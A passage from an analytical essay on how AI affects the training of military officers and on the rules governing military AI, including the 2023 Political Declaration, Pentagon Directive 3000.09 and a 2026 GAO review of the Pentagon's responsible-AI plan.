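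Lacey's point about age is a good answer to the fear of never-skilling, at least for today's war college students, but not to the fear of deskilling, because only people who have a skill can lose it. It also doesn't apply to recruits and lieutenants. Augier and Porchia, who have experimented with AI in their own military classrooms, give the example of bringing AI into initial training before people are competent without it. The point will also become weaker each year, since someone who was 18 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will turn 40 in 2044.

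Neither Lacey nor Woessner has strong evidence about what officers can do afterwards. Lacey relies partly on his students' opinions, but people can badly misjudge what they have learned with AI, as the Turkish pupils did. The Harvard result concerns AI that teaches, like the school tutor that removed most of the harm by withholding answers, so it provides little evidence about AI that writes a student's essay. Woessner relies mainly on what he has seen in class and gives no results showing that students who take exams without AI develop better judgement.

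Lacey and Woessner differ less in their teaching methods than in their rhetoric. Lacey's small groups and Woessner's oral exams both require students to explain themselves in person. Neither method is foolproof, since one of Lacey's students used AI to predict all four questions in an oral exam. They still disagree about whether officers need to write without help. Woessner has the better case if people find out whether an argument is coherent by writing it. Lacey could reply that they can find out just as well by defending it aloud to seven colleagues.

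Colleges could test this. Lacey already planned to split each seminar in two. He could choose at random which half writes without AI, and later give both halves the same unfamiliar problem to solve alone. One seminar of 15 students would be too small to give a reliable answer, but several colleges could pool their results over a few years. According to another War on the Rocks article, the existing debate has not produced a full plan, and bringing AI into these colleges will require overhauling the whole institution.

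### What the rules cover

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched, says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. But training is one of the less well-supported remedies, and the declaration doesn't ask states to test whether people can still do the work without AI.

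Other rules have a narrower scope. The UN talks in Geneva concern lethal autonomous weapons, so even a strong clause on automation bias there would not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence assessments. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers a missile battery that can fire without further human action, but not decision-support systems, such as a program that ranks targets and leaves the choice to an officer, even if the officer approves every target.

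For decision-support systems, the Pentagon relies more on its general principles for responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the director of a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, said the memo does not have the status of a department instruction.

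The GAO published its review on October 14, 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, and that the division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, although officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

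These figures are about administration, so they don't measure how carefully anyone checks an AI's output. An unfinished effort might be a minor document or an important safeguard. The figures also don't prove that the Pentagon has to choose between care and speed. Its 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, but according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the GAO noted that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster.

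The GAO surveyed ten AI projects, some at an early stage, and found that most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so the proportion may not hold for the rest. If nobody monitors a system, instructors won't learn which new mistakes to teach, and analysts may go on trusting an accuracy figure measured before the enemy changed its camouflage.
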